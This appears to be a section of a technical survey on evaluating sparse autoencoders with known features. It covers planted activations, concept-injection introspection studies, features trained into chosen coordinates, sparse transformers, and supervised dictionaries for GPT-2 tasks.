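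The random differences matter most for choosing what to plant. They have the covariance of real activations, yet their exponent is close to 2. Matching the covariance therefore makes a plant realistically difficult to read, but apparently doesn't make later layers respond to it as they would to a learned feature. Concept vectors and SAE directions are closer to learned features in this respect, but they introduce ambiguity and circularity.

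None of this affects a plant in stored activations, or one recorded immediately after the addition, because no later layer has processed it.

If activations are recorded at a later layer than the one where the feature was planted, the labelled strength may no longer be correct. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the activations with those from an undisturbed run. The difference along the added direction shrank roughly exponentially over the following layers. An SAE trained on those layers would receive a much weaker feature than the labels indicate, and a low recovery score might reflect the language model's response rather than a failure of the SAE. Researchers can correct the labels by running the model with and without the plant and using the remaining difference along d as the strength. This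 does not account for any changes in other directions.

### Concept-injection experiments

Experiments on introspection, the ability of a model to report on its own internal states, provide further evidence about what happens to an added direction. The researcher adds a concept vector v to the residual stream at one layer,

h′ = h + αv

and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought, and what the thought is about. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, computed v from the model's activations on a request to talk about a word, minus the average for other words. At the best strength, and at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, it made no false reports in 100 trials.

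Concept vectors worked best at strengths of 2 or 4. At low strengths the model usually reported nothing, and at high strengths it fixated on the concept or produced garbled text. The model didn't report random vectors until they were as long as concept vectors injected at strength 8, and even then it reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. This agrees with the evidence that later layers respond less to random directions than to directions the model uses.

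Values of α aren't comparable across studies because researchers define strength differently. Lindsey multiplies the raw difference vector, whose length varies by concept. Hahami and colleagues first scale the vector to length 1, so α is an absolute length. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, also multiply by the length of the activation at that token. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, instead multiply by the median activation length at that layer.

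These injections can be much larger, relative to the activations, than the features planted in a hybrid test. One of the main results from Hahami and colleagues uses α = 5 at layer 2, where Rubin and colleagues measured a median activation length of 2.46, so the added vector was about twice as long as a typical activation. Rubin and colleagues use injections up to four times the median length in their main experiment. The planted feature of strength 7 in the running example is a quarter of the average activation length, which makes it 8 to 16 times weaker than these injections in relative terms.

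### Does the model identify what was added?

A model might report a disturbance without any information about its content. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested this with 821 concepts in two large open models. The table gives the highest and lowest rates across injection layers, averaged over strengths and counting only coherent answers.

| Model | Detection | Correct naming |
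|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% (layer 30) to 3.6% (layer 80) | 13.9% (layer 70) to 1.3% (layer 80) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% (layer 30) to 4.3% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) to 0.7% (layer 80) |

When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75% of the time. Its wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, unrelated to the concept the researchers had injected. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones appeared later, up to about 43 words in at one layer. Stopping the injection at the end of the prompt hardly changed detection, but at layers 50 to 90 the model then mentioned the right concept less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection doesn't depend on content, and that the model names the concept correctly mainly because the injected vector pushes it to talk about that concept.

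Even detection may be partly an artefact, because injections can make a model more likely to say yes to anything. In Llama-3.1-8B, Hahami and colleagues found that the strongest early injection shifted the model toward "yes" by 3.19 logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities) when they asked about an injection, and by 3.22 when they asked factual questions whose answer is no. The shift was smaller than the model's initial preference for "no" of 3.96 logits, so the apparent accuracy of 97% only meant that the answer had moved in the right direction.

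Lindsey found no such effect in Opus 4.1 when asking unrelated questions. The result in Qwen was mixed. Lederman and Mahowald found that, at many layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Even at one of the layers where it reported injections into itself more often, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added text telling the model it was obsessed with some concept, without editing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often labelled this as an injection. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the text, they could not reliably tell it from an injection. The models may therefore be responding to anything unusual.

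### Replies to the objections

In some tasks, a model can't answer correctly just by tending to say yes. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. Llama-3.1-8B was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, but only for injections in early layers. Zou and colleagues used ten words and added the option "none". Across several ways of labelling the words, three models located the injection 44–66% of the time on average. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the models could not get the answer from the text. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an unusual internal state can count as introspection if the report depends on that state through an internal route.

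In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) answer the yes-bias objection by studying how Gemma3-27B detects injected vectors. If detection depended on one direction that promoted "yes", at most one of two opposite vectors could trigger it. They tested 1,000 difference vectors between pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, and in 23% of cases both the vector and its opposite triggered detection. They traced detection to many internal features that respond to different injected vectors and suppress a smaller group that promotes "no". When they kept the injection but restored the top features in that smaller group to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied on mostly separate mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction.

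Locating an injection may require little of what a model learns in training. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify which of nine sentences had been disturbed, using the activation at a later token. In networks with random weights, the classifier was right 31.5% of the time immediately after the list of sentences and 21.5% after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% without an injection. These injections were eight times the median activation length. When the injections were only as long as the median, the classifier was close to chance. The architecture alone can therefore carry a trace of a strong disturbance, but the model needed training to turn that trace into a correct answer.

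Results for random directions differ between the studies. In Zou and colleagues' task, models scored below chance when random directions were injected. Rubin and colleagues found that OLMo 3 32B located 32.6% of random injections and 42.8% of concept injections at layer 6, with chance at 11.1%. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Zou and colleagues selected the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test, and their models could answer "none", which counted as an error. OLMo had to choose a sentence, so even a weak trace of the injection could help it choose correctly.

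### What this means for planting in a running model

A model's ability to detect an added vector is not evidence that it uses the vector as a feature. The experiments suggest two ways a planted vector could make the results of an SAE trained at a later layer misleading.

First, attention carries traces of the plant to later tokens, which are labelled clean. Rubin and colleagues confirmed this by blocking attention to the injected tokens in all later layers, which completely removed the disturbance from later tokens. Blocking attention would be a poor remedy in a hybrid test because it would also stop the model from using those words. The experimenter can instead compare each token's activation with its undisturbed version and exclude tokens with large unlabelled changes from scoring. The same comparison would show whether a plant a quarter as long as the activation leaves traces strong enough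 to matter.

An SAE could also learn the model's general response to a disturbance. Macar and colleagues describe features that promote "no" and stop activating for many different injected concepts. A latent that captured such a response would appear to match many plants at once. They measured these features in a prompt about injected thoughts, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary text. To check for it, the experimenter can inject directions absent from the SAE's training data while running the model on held-out text. A latent that also responds to most of these directions is detecting the disturbance rather than a particular planted feature.

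Training can make a model's response to planted features more specific. Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to detect and name injected concepts. According to Macar and colleagues, a later version of this work reached 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming for concepts outside the training set, with no false reports. It also found that later layers gradually rotated the injected vectors towards a shared detection direction. An SAE trained at those layers might find the shared direction more easily than the individual concepts. Recording activations at the layer where the experimenter adds the feature avoids all of these effects, but the test then doesn't measure how the model would use the feature.

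## Tests in which the model itself carries the known feature

A feature added to stored activations plays no part in the language model's computation. Researchers can get a known feature that does play a part by training a model to write it in a chosen place, building a model out of known units, or estimating the direction of a property that a model already uses. With each method, they lose some control over the feature's direction, when it fires, or how strong it is.

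### Training features into chosen coordinates

Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, reserved 16 of the 3,072 residual-stream coordinates of Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. They assigned one to four neighbouring coordinates to each of five features: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. The model had to hold a feature's coordinates at a fixed positive value when its answer required knowledge of that subject, and at zero otherwise.

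In the first stage of training, Ye and Cui wrote the correct values into the reserved coordinates at every layer, so that the model could learn to use them. In the second stage, they stopped doing so and penalised the model for wrong values:

loss = text loss + λ · average of (h − t)²

The text loss is the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions, h is the value of a reserved coordinate, and t is its target. The average covers all reserved coordinates and layers, and λ grew during training. Other language models wrote the training text, about 100 million tokens, to require random subsets of the five features.

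From layer 5 onward, the trained model reliably wrote the correct values. To test whether it also used them, Ye and Cui overwrote them. When they asked for a funny story with "animals" and "dogs" forced on, the story was about a dog. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, it was about an owl and a squirrel. When they asked for the model's favourite animal with "animals" off and "food" on, the answer was about cooking. These are individual examples without a success rate, but the last is striking because the question was about animals. Any representation of animals that remained elsewhere in the model was too weak to override the forced values.

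Linear probes gave a more systematic but less direct test. On the original model, probes that used all the coordinates detected the five features with an average accuracy of 82.3%. On the trained model, probes that excluded the reserved coordinates averaged 71.9%. Accuracy for finance, which had no reserved coordinates, fell by only 1.6 points. Training had therefore moved some of the information into the reserved coordinates, but not all of it, since accuracy for programming was still 93.2% without them.

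These results suggest that the model came to depend on the reserved coordinates, though it kept partial copies of the features elsewhere. Ye and Cui attribute this to efficiency, since a second copy takes up capacity the model could use for something else. The first stage of training strongly encouraged the model to use the injected values, because they revealed what the answer would be about and so made its next tokens easier to predict, although Ye and Cui argue that nothing in the training required the model to use them.

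The leftover copies would complicate an SAE test in the same way as a natural feature that fires on exactly the same tokens as a planted one. If a copy is at right angles to the assigned direction and half as strong as the values in the reserved coordinates, a latent that captures both has a cosine similarity of only 0.89 with the assigned direction.

In other respects, the feature would be unusually easy to find. The penalty keeps the feature's coordinates near zero whenever the feature is absent, so there is little background noise along its direction, and no other feature shares those coordinates. This is a prediction, since Ye and Cui did not train SAEs on the model.

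Reserving coordinates also makes the model somewhat worse at predicting text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved coordinates, 12.04 with 64 and 12.22 with 128. Installing 100 features with one coordinate each would therefore raise perplexity by about 10%.

Another way to install a feature is to control which weights learn from which tokens. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 303 million parameters from scratch. Whenever the next token was "California", they blocked the training signal in layers 6–18 to every residual-stream coordinate except one. After training, adding a number to that coordinate steered the model towards writing about California. But the coordinate also lined up with the model's output directions for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had trained normally. So the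 experimenter knows the direction in advance, but still has to find out what it represents and when it is active.

Installation can also work on a much larger scale. For Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, labelled more than a trillion tokens of text using a list of over 33,000 concepts. Just before its output layer, the model forms the sum

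Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + u + ε

where Kᵢ is the learned direction of concept i and kᵢ is its activation. The vector u holds further concepts that have no labels, and ε is whatever remains. This has the same form as the data in a hybrid test, with u + ε as the background, but here the model computes every kᵢ from the text and uses the sum to predict tokens. An experimenter could train an SAE on these sums and compare its latents with the concept directions.

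Even this test would probably be easier than finding natural features, because part of the training pushes u to be uncorrelated with the labelled concepts. The test also requires pretraining a model with the concepts built in. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

### Building a model from known sparse units

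In an ordinary transformer, each MLP adds up the output vectors of its neurons, but so many neurons are active at once, and respond to so many things, that they make a poor answer key. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, changed this by letting only a few neurons fire on each token:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

The main model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active per token, so its output is a sum of up to eight columns of V_out, which the paper calls value vectors. The experimenter can read the vectors' directions from the weights and their strengths from the neurons' activity.

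The model was trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Its neurons scored 0.866 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 for one with equally wide MLPs. For example, one neuron responds to loud noises in a story, and another to the lesson at the end.

Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with transcoders on the middle layer. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. Each had 8,192 latents, one for every neuron. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each true value vector and the closest learned vector.

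| Sparsity rule | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, 8 active | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The SAE's poor result is surprising because the data fit its assumptions exactly. Every output is a sparse sum of fixed directions with non-negative strengths, and the dictionary is large enough to hold all of them. The transcoder has a harder task, because it must learn when each neuron fires using a different vector from the one it reconstructs. Yet its reconstruction error was also lower, at 0.01 of the output's variance against 0.038 for the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can reconstruct outputs using convenient but wrong directions, while a transcoder has less freedom to do this because it has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour.

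The closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24 with a value vector. The averages don't show how the matches are distributed. The transcoder's average of 0.709 could mean that it found 62% of the vectors exactly and matched the rest no better than chance, or that it found nearly all of them approximately. Under the first interpretation, the SAE would have found 30% exactly.

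The transcoder may also have an advantage in this model because its design closely resembles the sparse MLP it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues respond that it still performed best with other sparsity rules, but in every version, as in the MLP, a sparse set of units takes the input and adds fixed vectors to the output. Some evidence suggests that transcoders find neurons in ordinary models too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that, across 13 openly available transcoders, single neurons account for a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers. This does not settle whether neurons are the right features to look for in those models.

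The sparse model has an important advantage over planted features for testing SAEs because every part of its MLP output has a known source. The experimenter can therefore count false latents, as in a fully synthetic test. The neurons also fire together in patterns learned from real text, so the experimenter doesn't need a generator to imitate those patterns. This applies only to the MLP outputs, not to the whole residual stream.

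The neurons have causal effects. For a story about a hungry boy looking for something to do, the model gave the next word "eat" a probability of 0.98. Switching off all but 11 chosen neurons preserved about 95% of that probability. Switching off only those 11 cut it to about a fifth, while switching off 11 random neurons hardly changed it. For 15 of 16 prompts, keeping at most 50 neurons was enough to reach the 95% level.

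In exchange for this control, the test is limited to a small model with an unusual architecture and a narrow range of subjects. The model also needed MLPs eight times as wide as those of the ordinary model with similar prediction error. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models they trained, so other researchers don't have to train them again.

They also brought superposition back by training an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller MLP drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. An SAE trained on those 1,024 activations could be scored on whether its latents fire when the original neurons do. That test would be closer to the problem SAEs are meant to solve in language models, although the smaller MLP is only an approximate copy of the sparse one.

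Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, specify each model's whole computation in advance. Their benchmark contains 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out a known algorithm with particular attention heads and MLPs. During training, they replace one component's activation with its activation on another input, and require the output to change as it would in the algorithm. They also replace the activations of components that should play no part, and penalise any change in the output.

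The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than weights compiled directly from a program. Most models took between one and eight hours to train on a single GPU. The benchmark showed a clear difference between two methods for finding circuits, the sets of components that perform a task, which earlier tests had rated about equal. It is less useful for SAEs because the experimenter knows which component carries each variable but not the variable's direction. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, since such small models have too few features for a meaningful result.

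### Estimating the directions that a task uses

The surrounding activations are most natural when the experimenter leaves the model unchanged and uses features it already has. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had traced the attention heads involved and found that they use three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

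The method estimates a direction for each value of each attribute, much as researchers compute a concept vector. For example, the direction for Mary as the recipient is the average activation over prompts where Mary is the recipient minus the average over all prompts.

The overall average plus the three relevant directions approximates the activation for any prompt. The full set of directions is called a supervised dictionary because the experimenter supplies the labels.

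Sampling error limits how precisely the averages can estimate a direction. Suppose 10,000 prompts use 100 names equally often, so each average covers 100 prompts. The error in each average is a tenth of the typical distance between an activation and the average for its name. If the true feature is 0.3 times as long as that distance, the cosine between the estimate and the true feature is about 0.95. More prompts would reduce this error but wouldn't correct a poor choice of attributes.

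Makelov and colleagues therefore test what the directions do in the model:

- **Sufficiency:** they replace the activations of a group of heads with the approximation and check whether the model still prefers the right name.
- **Necessity:** they remove the part that the approximation explains and check whether the preference disappears.
- **Control:** they subtract the direction for one name, add the direction for another, and check whether the model responds as it would to a prompt with the new name.

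The same tests apply to an SAE, whose latents don't need to match the estimated directions. This is fairer if the SAE has learned a different but equally useful description. To test control, the experimenter removes one latent and adds another. An SAE with a latent for every combination of names could pass by replacing nearly the whole activation, so the researchers also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

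SAEs with an L1 penalty did well on sufficiency and necessity when trained on the task's own prompts, but they gave poor control. TopK SAEs and gated SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary on control. This changed the finding in the 2024 version of *Towards Principled Evaluations* that SAEs were less successful than supervised features at controlling the model. However, the setting was favourable because the training data contained little besides the three attributes and the TopK SAE had exactly three active latents. L1 SAEs trained on general web text did worse on all three tests.

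The 2024 version also reports that SAEs often missed a feature that mattered to the model when another feature was only slightly stronger. An experimenter could test this directly by planting two overlapping features, varying the difference in their strengths, and finding the point at which the SAE misses the weaker one.

Supervised dictionaries are hard to use elsewhere mainly because somebody has to find the relevant parts of the model first. Venhoff and colleagues automated this step in *SAGE*. They compare pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and use gradients to estimate how much each connection between attention heads contributes to the change in output. They keep the connections with the largest average effects over 250 pairs, then compute the dictionary from 10,000 prompts. They also fit the strength of each direction to each activation, whereas Makelov and colleagues fixed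 it at 1.

*SAGE* also avoids training a separate SAE for every head. It takes the latents that are active in a residual-stream SAE, keeps those that point in roughly the same direction as the head's output, and refits their strengths. This lets researchers test released SAEs, but a low score could come from either the workaround or the SAE.

On the GPT-2 task, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for sufficiency and necessity, and more than 90% of its edits succeeded. Two released SAEs did much worse, and even changing 16 latents usually failed to alter the repeated name or the order of the names. On a second task, continuing a repeated pattern, at least 80% of the supervised dictionary's edits succeeded in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-2-2B, SAE edits with 16 changes succeeded 40–50% of the time for the group of connections that responded best.

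Like the supervised probe in a hybrid test, the supervised dictionary serves as an upper bound, not a competing method. A general SAE is trained without labels, and a feature such as "Mary is the recipient" may be too rare in ordinary text for the SAE to learn a latent for it. Both studies also use prompts built from templates, so the activations, though real, cover only a tiny part of what the model does and a few attributes at a time.

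### How the designs compare

The table sets these designs beside fully synthetic tests, such as the one by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, and features planted in stored activations.

| Design | Knowledge of the direction | Surrounding activations | Causal effect in a language model | Can count false latents? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic data | exact | generated | none | yes | unknown realism |
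| Plants in stored activations | exact | real | none | no | artificial firing and strength |
| Features trained into coordinates | assigned, but copies may remain elsewhere | real, altered by training | yes, shown in examples | no | retraining and slightly worse predictions |
| Sparse MLP with known neurons | exact, read from the weights | learned from simple stories | yes | yes, for MLP outputs | a small, unusual model trained from scratch |
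| Supervised dictionaries | estimated from averages | unaltered, but from templated prompts | yes, measured by edits | no | labelled prompts for each task, and few features |
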